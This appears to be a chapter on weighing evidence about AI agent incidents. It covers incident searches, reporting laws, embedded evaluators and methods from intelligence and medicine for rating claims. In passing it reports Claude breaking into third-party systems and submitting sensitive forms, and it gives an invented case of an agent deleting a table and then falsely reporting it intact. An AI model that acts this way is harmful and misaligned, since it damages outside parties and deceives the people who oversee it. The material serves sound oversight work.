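The catalogue developed from a pilot study in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms of that access with unusual candour.

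- A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymize their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report.
- METR left out some unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

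METR says it stands by its conclusions, and that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the terms and some smaller judgments. Readers can give the published findings considerable weight because METR had access that few outsiders get, but it would be a mistake to treat the absence of a criticism as a favourable finding. Because companies had the right to exit silently, readers also cannot tell from the list of participants whether another company joined and then left.

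### What a clean search proves

After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can, because the July report does not state how many of the runs actually had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate would be 1%.

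The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. To publish quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would not have revealed the incident, because it was not among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

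Raftari argues that a clean review is weak evidence unless the organization can show that its transcripts are complete, its logs are intact, its search is sensitive enough and someone independent has validated the result. The wider search largely meets the first condition. The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. The search found all four known incidents, but one that catches only 47% of such incidents would do the same about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it ran the search, and an unknown incident might leave different traces.

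A search's sensitivity also affects what finding no incidents can rule out. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the incident rate of about 3/n for n runs, assuming the search would have caught every incident. If it catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes about 3/(s × n), so halving the sensitivity doubles the limit. This correction cannot be made for runs that the search never included.

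The search result is also limited to severe incidents, since the September statement concerned only those at least as serious as the four break-ins. The statement is therefore consistent with the milder cases from tests and internal use that Anthropic described in October, including some in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Summarizing the statement as "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

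METR (2026) reported a similar result in August, saying it had done an "initial scan" of its own tests and currently had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. This careful wording makes clear that the search was preliminary and that the conclusion could change. To judge how strong the evidence is, readers would also need to know how many runs METR scanned and how it looked for incidents.

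Anthropic agreed to an independent METR investigation of the four Claude incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That would address Raftari's requirement for independent validation, and METR might also find out whether the logs have gaps.

### Reporting laws

Some disclosures are now mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for large developers. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

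These laws should reduce the number of serious incidents that companies keep private, but their definitions leave out most agent failures. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. None of the known break-ins by Claude or Gemini clearly qualifies, and neither does a typical case of an agent deleting a database.

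The public will learn less than the authorities do. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information each year. The EU's reporting duty does not require publication. Developers can report only the incidents they discover, so the companies with the best monitoring may file the most reports.

New laws can also distort trends. Kumar and colleagues cite a database of security breaches whose maintainers warn that legal reporting requirements skew which breaches it contains. If recorded agent incidents rise in 2027, part of the increase could come from New York's new deadline.

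### Embedded evaluators

Laws can compel companies to disclose what they know, while outside evaluators may find things a company has missed or misunderstood. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had much weaker terms. It drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to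 remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, so redactions in a report on incidents could be lighter. But it shows that an evaluator can see more evidence while readers still see little of it. METR was free to share its main conclusions and could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers of such a report have to trust METR more because they cannot check the reasoning, but they at least know that something is missing, which the pilot's terms did not guarantee.

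In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, including when OpenAI uses them internally. Outsiders have had almost no view of failures in internal use. Apollo also secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

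Many AI safety researchers consider this inadequate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get. An assessor with a narrow scope can miss an incident because they never receive the relevant records, as happened in Anthropic's first search.

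Embedded evaluators could also help with the missing denominators, because a developer's logs contain uneventful sessions as well as failures. An evaluator with enough access could count both, using one definition of failure and one detection method. Publishing the result may be harder, since companies often treat their agents' usage figures as commercially sensitive.

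## Combining several pieces of evidence

A user's screenshot, a developer's statement and a laboratory test may all support the same claim about an agent. How much they should raise a reader's confidence depends on how strong each one is and whether they are independent of each other.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose investigators suspect that a coding agent deleted a company's customer records. An employee who works with the agent would have a 50% chance of reporting the deletion if it had happened, and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if it had not. The employee's report therefore favours the claim by 5 to 1.

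To combine items, investigators start with the odds before any of this evidence came in and multiply by each ratio in turn:

new odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio

If similar suspicions have proved right one time in ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, raise the odds to 25 to 9, a probability of 74%. But if the second employee only repeats what the first one said, the second report would appear whether or not the deletion happened. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 5 to 9, where the first report left them, and the probability is 36%.

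Investigators often can't tell whether a second report is a copy of the first, and a 50% chance that it is removes most of its value. If the second employee has an even chance of repeating the first, the second report would appear 75% of the time when the claim is true and 55% of the time when it is false. The ratio is about 1.4, which gives a probability of 43%.

The same method works for evidence against a claim. Suppose the two reports are independent, but a search of the complete logs, using a method that catches 80% of deletions, finds no deletion. The chance of that result is 20% if the deletion happened and 100% if it did not, so the ratio is 1 to 5. The probability that the deletion happened falls from 74% to 36%.

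For most evidence about agents, nobody has measured these ratios, and the prior odds are often a guess too. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the same two independent reports would give a probability of only 20%. The calculation is still worth doing with several sets of numbers because it can show which assumption the conclusion depends on.

### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, one account reaches an analyst by several routes and seems to confirm itself. US intelligence made this mistake in several forms before the 2003 Iraq war. An Iraqi asylum seeker code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence a made-up story about mobile factories for biological weapons. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an official US inquiry published in 2005, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him in under two years. In October 2002, US agencies stated with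 "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because of his account.

Three other people had each provided one report that appeared to support Curveball. One of them later took back his statement. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service had judged another to be a fabricator in 2002, but the Defense Intelligence Agency failed to recall his report, and analysts started using it again within months. The WMD Commission also found the third source problematic. Yet Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that other sources had "corroborated" the eyewitness account. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) points out that only one American official had met Curveball before the invasion, and that official had doubts about him.

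So far, this was repetition and false corroboration. A closed loop formed only after the invasion, when US-led forces captured two trailers. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some parts resembled the factories he had described, and the CIA cited the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. The trailers seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but he had helped to identify them. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

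The Commission also describes three reports about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger, all of which came from one set of forged documents. One document dated a meeting Wednesday, July 7, 2000, but that day was a Friday. Anyone who examined the documents had a good chance of spotting the forgery, while counting the reports could only make the deal look better established.

A story about an AI-controlled drone spread from a single source in 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a London conference. According to PolitiFact's summary of his account, the drone had been rewarded in training for destroying missile sites, so it attacked the operator, who sometimes told it not to destroy them. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

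Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to a conference report by the host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. In a correction added on 2 June, the society wrote that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

However many outlets carried the story, the only account came from Hamilton, who had not seen such a test. His rank and job would probably have earned him a good letter grade for reliability under the Admiralty Code, so rating the source would not have exposed the problem, though asking who ran the test and when might have. The Air Force had an interest in denying the story, but there was no evidence for its denial to outweigh once Hamilton withdrew his account.

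Agents can also produce several pieces of evidence about themselves. A coding agent might repair a flaw, write a test for the repair, run the test and summarise the result for a human reviewer. The repair, the test and the summary could all contain the same misunderstanding. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, warns that plausible explanations can become substitutes for evidence, and recommends "decoupled evidence" as a design principle. A test that another team wrote, or a log that the agent can't edit, would be a more independent check.

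Before combining items, it therefore helps to trace each one to the person or instrument that first recorded the event, and to count those origins instead of the reports. This also guards against source laundering. Laboratory results need the same check, since two studies that use the same judge model may share its errors. Keeping a list of the conclusions that depend on each origin makes it easier to revise them all if that origin is retracted.

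### GRADE and bodies of research

Likelihood ratios are hard to estimate when the evidence is a collection of studies with different flaws. Medical reviewers often use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the same trials might provide high certainty about deaths and low certainty about quality of life.

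The starting level depends on the type of study. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of GRADE in which randomised trials start at high. Non-randomised studies start at low, because the patients who received a treatment may already have differed from those who did not. Reviewers can then lower the rating for any of five reasons, by one or two levels each, but never below very low.

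| Reason to lower certainty | In medicine | For a claim about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the study could distort its result | The judge model counts some refusals as successful attacks |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree without a clear reason | Two teams test the same model on similar tasks and report 2% and 40% |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in question | The test used an older model, a staged task or disabled safeguards |
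| Imprecision | Too few patients to estimate the effect well | The agent failed in 3 of 20 runs |
| Publication bias | Striking results are more likely to appear in print | A vendor publishes the attacks that worked and leaves out the rest |

Publication bias is especially hard to rate because it requires inferences about missing evidence, as BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains. Guyatt and colleagues treat a set of small, industry-funded studies as a reason to suspect it. Developers and security vendors produce much of the published testing of agents, so the same suspicion often applies.

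Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for non-randomised studies. One reason is a very large effect, as when deletions fall from 30% of sessions to 1% after a company removes a permission. Another is a dose-response gradient, where the effect grows with the cause, as when an agent's failure rate climbs steadily as it gets more permissions. A third is that the remaining uncontrolled differences would have hidden the effect. If failures fell after a company added approval steps, even though it gave its agents riskier work in the same month, the approval steps probably reduced failures by at least the measured amount.

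Guyatt and colleagues give a rule for combining sound and flawed studies. If the sound studies provide substantial evidence and the flawed ones give similar results, reviewers use all of them and don't lower the rating for bias. If the results differ in an important way, reviewers use only the sound studies. Under this rule, ten weak tests of an agent can't override a few good ones when their results conflict.

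Raters still have to use judgment. Some checklists for bias include items that GRADE treats as indirectness or imprecision, so a careless rater could penalise one flaw twice. Review teams also disagree about whether one, two or three serious flaws put a study at high risk of bias. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

GRADE fits laboratory work on agents quite well. Researchers can restart the same agent from the same point and change one thing, which gives a closer comparison than a drug trial can. In the UK AI Security Institute's reruns of the Mythos 5 attack, adding a clear prohibition cut attacks from every run to 3 of 25. The evidence that the prohibition works on that model in that simulation starts with a rating of high, and the effect is so large that the small number of runs matters little. The same result is much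 less direct evidence that prohibitions restrain agents in ordinary office work, because the experiment covered one model, a hacking task and a simulated internet. For that claim, a rater might reasonably lower the rating by two levels, to low.

Evidence from real use fits less well because it seldom includes a controlled comparison. A list of agent incidents resembles a medical case series, which follows patients who all received a treatment and has no comparison group. Case series almost always provide very low-certainty evidence about whether a treatment works.

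Harms that happen only to people who receive the treatment are an important exception. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Hospital records showed bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 patients and perforation in 0.85 per 1,000. Both are so rare in people who haven't had a colonoscopy that the study provides high certainty even without a comparison group.

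Some claims about agent failures don't need a control group. For example, only an agent that reads invoices can obey an instruction hidden in one, so a company with complete logs could estimate how often this happens. But a claim that agents lose more data than human staff would need a comparison with staff doing similar work.

The rapid replacement of models is a more serious problem. Trials of a drug can accumulate over decades because its active ingredient stays the same, but a developer may replace an agent's model within months, before a second team has repeated the first test. Lowering every rating for this reason would leave most claims at low or very low, with little to distinguish them. Naming the model version in each rating would instead allow a failure that persists across several generations of models to count as better supported than one seen in a single version.

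GRADE also doesn't help much in choosing between rival explanations of why an agent did something on one particular occasion.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method that intelligence agencies teach for choosing between explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to stop people from collecting support for the explanation they already prefer. The analyst puts the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, and scores each combination from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). The analyst then discards evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well and adds up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

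In this invented example, a user reports that a coding agent deleted a database table and then said the table was intact. "Operator instruction" means somebody told the agent to do this.

| Evidence | Deception | Error | Operator instruction | Hoax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's database records show that the table disappeared at the stated time | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| The user's log contains the deletion command and the false message | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
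| The agent received a "table not found" notice before it sent the message | +2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| The agent's instructions forbid deletions and require honest reports | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| In reruns with a more clearly worded notice, the agent always reports the loss | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total of negative scores | −2 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

Error is the best-supported explanation. The table shows that the reruns are the most useful evidence for distinguishing error from deception, and that nobody has yet looked for evidence that would distinguish a hoax from the other explanations without relying on the user.

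The totals are less useful. The user controls both the database records and the log, so a determined hoaxer could have faked both, but the method counts them as two separate points against a hoax. It also leaves supporting evidence out of the totals. In an example from *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), a hypothesis with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one with scores of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, because only negative scores count. Nor does the method account for prior odds, such as how often similar posts turn out to be hoaxes. Dhami et al. (2019) note that its results can depart from a proper probability calculation when some hypotheses are much more likely than others at the start.

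Likelihood ratios avoid some of these problems. Suppose the "not found" notice favours deception over error by 3 to 1, because an agent that had misunderstood would have been less likely to receive it. If the reruns favour error by 8 to 1, the two items together favour error by 8 to 3. The numbers are guesses, but another analyst can see and dispute them.

Experiments have not supported the claim in Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH) that the method is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four invented tribes, given the tribes' sizes and 12 facts about him.

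The ACH group's answers differed from the calculated probabilities by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 points for the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that ACH helped. Each person's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the control group. The ACH group was much better at recognising which facts were useful, but the members who did this best were no more accurate than the rest of their group.

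Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used more realistic material. Their 227 participants judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks that contained words such as "likely" and informants' reports with Admiralty ratings. ACH users were no more logically consistent than people without a method. The paper also summarises an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was easier to see. This is a serious weakness for assessing agent claims, because copied reports are common.

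These experiments supplied the possible answers, so they couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed, which may be its main benefit for agent incidents. It seems reasonable to keep the table as a checklist and leave out the totals.

Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% worked better in Mandel's experiment. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each loses five points. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from smoothing out extreme guesses. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which averaging random answers did not. Small groups achieved most of the reduction in error, so two or three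 people who estimate separately before they confer may be enough.

### Turning kinds of evidence into scores

Some schemes assign a fixed number to each kind of evidence. *AgentStripes* rates 40 features of a released agent, such as whether it needs approval for consequential actions, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). It then multiplies each rating by a fixed credit for the kind of evidence behind it.

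| Evidence that the feature exists | Credit |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration (0.90 for three features that no run could demonstrate) | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| The assessor's own test, or independent testing | 1.00 |

Each safeguard's score is (rating ÷ 3) × credit. A strong safeguard that appears only in the documentation gets 1 × 0.50, or 0.50. An adequate safeguard that the assessor can see in the code gets ⅔ × 0.70, or about 0.47. The two scores are nearly equal, although the safeguard found only in the documentation might not exist.

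The paper calls the credits "uncalibrated ordinal conventions". They rank kinds of evidence, but a credit of 0.85 does not mean the rating has an 85% chance of being right. A likelihood ratio is usually a guess too, but it is a guess about how often something happens, so researchers could check it against resolved cases, which they cannot do with a credit.

In a trial on 30 public agents, varying the credits, weights and similar settings together changed the final level, which runs from 0 to 7, for at most one agent. Minimum requirements for particular safeguards determined nearly all of the levels, so one weak safeguard could keep an agent at a lower level despite a good average.

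The choice of documents mattered more than the choice of judges. When a second panel of AI judges graded the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In a separate comparison, where the panel changed and usually the files did too, only 11 of 22 levels matched. All the judges came from one family of models, so even the first result may overstate how well different assessors would agree.

*AgentStripes* describes an older scheme for machine-learning systems, the ML Test Score, which gives half a point for a check that staff run by hand and a full point for an automated one. The overall score is the lowest of the four section scores, so a team can't make up for neglecting one area by doing well in another.

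### When to keep the ratings separate

Averaging the probabilities of a claim's parts can be badly misleading when all the parts have to be true. Suppose the claim is that an agent deleted a table and lied about it on purpose. There is a 95% chance that the table disappeared, a 90% chance that the agent deleted it if it disappeared, and a 10% chance that the agent meant to deceive if it deleted the table. The average is 65%, but the probability of the whole claim is the product, about 9%. A reader who sees the separate figures can accept that the agent deleted the table while doubting that it meant to deceive.

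A profile of separate ratings is also better when readers have different decisions to make. An engineer choosing permissions may need to know only that the agent can delete a table, while an insurer needs evidence about how often it happens and what it costs. Separate ratings are also easier to update. A new model version may make an old failure rate obsolete without casting doubt on what happened last year. *AgentStripes* itself states that "a bare stripe count is not a result" and requires assessors to publish the range of possible levels and the mix of evidence behind them.

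A single score is more useful for sorting thousands of reports, because nobody has time to read a profile of each one. The score should first be shown to predict real outcomes, as the exploit forecasts of EPSS have been for software flaws. *AgentStripes* proposes a study of whether its scores predict failures in tests, but the study has not yet been run.

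## Stating likelihood and confidence

Most readers see only the sentence that reports an assessor's conclusion about an agent, however carefully the assessor weighed the evidence. That sentence often uses words like "likely" and "possible", which the writer and the reader may understand very differently.

In 1951, the US intelligence analyst Sherman Kent noticed that people can read the same phrase about likelihood very differently. A US estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department reader took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

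Kent attached percentages to a few standard phrases. His first table had 11 phrases, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so he cut it to five. He reserved "possible", with no adjective, for important events that analysts could neither rule out nor give odds for. He also criticised "apparently", "suggests" and "reportedly", which let writers hint at a judgment without taking responsibility for it. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that his definitions gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary.

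A survey published alongside the essay supported some of his choices. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 analysts and 63 policy officers to put percentages on common expressions. Among the analysts, 90% placed "probably" within ten points of 75%, and 83% placed "likely" within ten points of 70%. Only 58% agreed that closely on "suggests", 53% on "possibly" and 49% on "serious possibility". At least a fifth thought no number fitted "reportedly", a common word in accounts of agent incidents.

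### The standards in Directive 203

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. Congress required such standards in 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the first version in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), has since had technical amendments.

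It contains nine standards for analysts' reports. The table applies the five most relevant to a claim that an agent deleted a company's database table.

| Standard | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Describe the sources | Who supplied the log, what they could observe, and what they stood to gain |
| Express uncertainty | How likely it is that the agent deleted the table, how good the basis for that judgment is, and what is missing |
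| Separate information, assumptions and judgments | Information: the log contains a deletion command. Assumption: nobody altered the log. Judgment: the agent deleted the table |
| Consider alternatives | A colleague or a scheduled script might have sent the command |
| Explain changes of view | What new evidence or reasoning led to a different conclusion from last month's |

Analysts have to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it were wrong. The judgment in the table, for example, would lose most of its support if someone had altered the log. Analysts should also name evidence that would change their view, such as a backup copy of the log that lacks the command.

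The remaining standards cover relevance to the reader, clear argument, accurate judgments and useful graphics. Under the accuracy standard, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Someone who writes only that an agent "may have" deleted a table can never be wrong, but tells the reader very little.

In September 2026, Anthropic revised its July account of the break-ins and described the reruns that had changed its view. Without that explanation, readers could not have told whether the evidence had changed or only the wording.

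### Scales of likelihood

Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government says began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses another scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010).

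| Kent | Directive 203 | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
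| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The same word can cover different probability ranges on different scales. A 60% probability is "likely" on the American and British scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for exactly 50%.

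None of these scales suits the failure rate of an agent in a single session, which is often far below 1%. The likelihood also depends on how many sessions the sentence covers. Suppose an agent deletes a table in 0.03% of sessions. A deletion in the next session is extremely unlikely, but if sessions are independent, the chance of at least one deletion in 10,000 sessions is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A writer could therefore call the same failure "a remote chance" or "almost certain". The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) require every judgment to have a timeframe as well as a probability, which solves part of this problem. For agents, the writer should also give the number of sessions.

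### What confidence means

Likelihood is how probable a claim is, while confidence is how well supported that judgment is. Under Directive 203, confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

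The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. In a 2019 paper released in 2024, the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, found that agencies used different criteria for the levels. All gave most weight to the sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. The paper also describes a 1976 experiment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material. The agency later dropped this system.

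British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex or changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to increase confidence. For AI agents, the third criterion would cover the frequent replacement of models.

The IPCC uses a more explicit method, in which writers rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. Like GRADE in medicine, the method rates a body of evidence rather than a single report. It leaves more to the writers' judgment than GRADE does, because the same combination of evidence and agreement can lead to different confidence levels.

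The IPCC guidance allows writers to state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming. A writer could therefore state as fact that prompt injection can succeed against agents, because the evidence is robust and agreement is high. There is much less evidence about how often agents scheme in ordinary use, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it. A writer who rated that evidence as limited and the agreement as low would, under the guidance, report those two ratings without assigning a confidence level.

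Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell writers to give a likelihood for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and not to use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. These rules prevent a guess from looking like a measurement, but they can leave a decision-maker without any estimate. The method has also proved hard to apply. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that earlier writers used the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

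### How readers understand the terms

Printing a table of definitions barely helps readers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. One group saw only the words. A second could click a link to the directive's table, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

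On average, answers overlapped with the official range by 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw numbers in brackets. The link and the hover text did not help much. In an earlier experiment with IPCC statements, brackets helped less, raising consistency from 27% to 40%. Participants in that experiment clicked on the link to the definitions only about one time in eight.

The overlap measure penalizes precise answers. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% falls within the directive's range of 55–80% but scores only 40%, because the 10 points the ranges share are divided by the full 25. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* rescored the data with a more lenient measure and still found that brackets helped.

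Another remedy is to choose definitions that match how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that people understood such definitions better than the official American, British and IPCC ones of the time. This might reduce misunderstandings but could not remove them, since people interpret the same word differently. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* says that one person might take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%.

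The main argument for using words alone is that an exact number can suggest more knowledge than the writer has. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* discusses the principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the evidence allows. A range such as 60–80% satisfies this principle and is still clearer than a word. Numerical estimates also make it possible to check a forecaster's accuracy. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) uses more than 60,000 judgments from nearly 2,000 national security officials to study overconfidence, which would be much harder if each official meant something different by "likely".

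The framing of a numerical result can affect how people read it. An agent that resists 97% of attacks sounds safer than one that fails against 3%, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures.

Readers also have trouble distinguishing likelihood from confidence. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran experiments with 481 and 624 people, including 41 intelligence analysts. The stated confidence level had more effect on where readers placed the range of probabilities than on how wide they made it, although in principle low confidence should widen the range. Both analysts and non-experts made this mistake, so a reader told that an event is likely, with low confidence, may conclude that it is less likely.

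When the researchers asked for a best estimate and for upper and lower limits for the same word at different points in the session, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the non-experts gave inconsistent answers for "likely" and "unlikely". Most participants thought numbers were more informative, but the analysts were about evenly split on which format they preferred.

### How consistently raters apply the directive

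A standard for reports is useful only if people can agree on whether a report meets it. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested this in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018). They had postgraduate students rate reports on reasoning puzzles against eight criteria based on the directive, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means full consistency between raters.

In the first experiment, 41 students with no training rated 27 reports, and agreement was only 0.29. In the second, 36 new students first spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on ratings for a practice report. They then separately rated 13 reports that had produced little agreement in the first experiment. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the average gap between two students' scores for the same report fell from 5.4 to 4.1 points out of 24. The trained students' scores also matched those of experienced evaluators more closely.

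These results are encouraging but imprecise. The 95% interval for the trained students' agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.89, so it includes no agreement. The students who had practised together also rated the same report afterwards, so they may have agreed partly because they had just discussed the criteria with each other. Students from different groups might have agreed less.

Training increased the students' agreement on how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about its description of sources, its logic and the accuracy of its judgments. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that nobody should assess a report alone. They did not test whether reports that score well reach more accurate conclusions, so a report on an agent could follow the directive closely and still be wrong.

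### Whether a 99% judgment can have low confidence

The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical, for example, for an analyst to write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then state low confidence in that judgment. The directive doesn't forbid this combination as long as the two statements are in separate sentences.

The argument against combining a very high likelihood with low confidence is partly mathematical. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 99% chance that an agent deleted a table. Low confidence suggests that better evidence could easily change this estimate, but it can rise by only one point, so a large fall has to be improbable. If there were a 10% chance that the full log would reduce the estimate to 50%, today's estimate could be no higher than 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%, or 95%. For an estimate of 99%, the chance of a fall to 50% can't be more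 than 2%.

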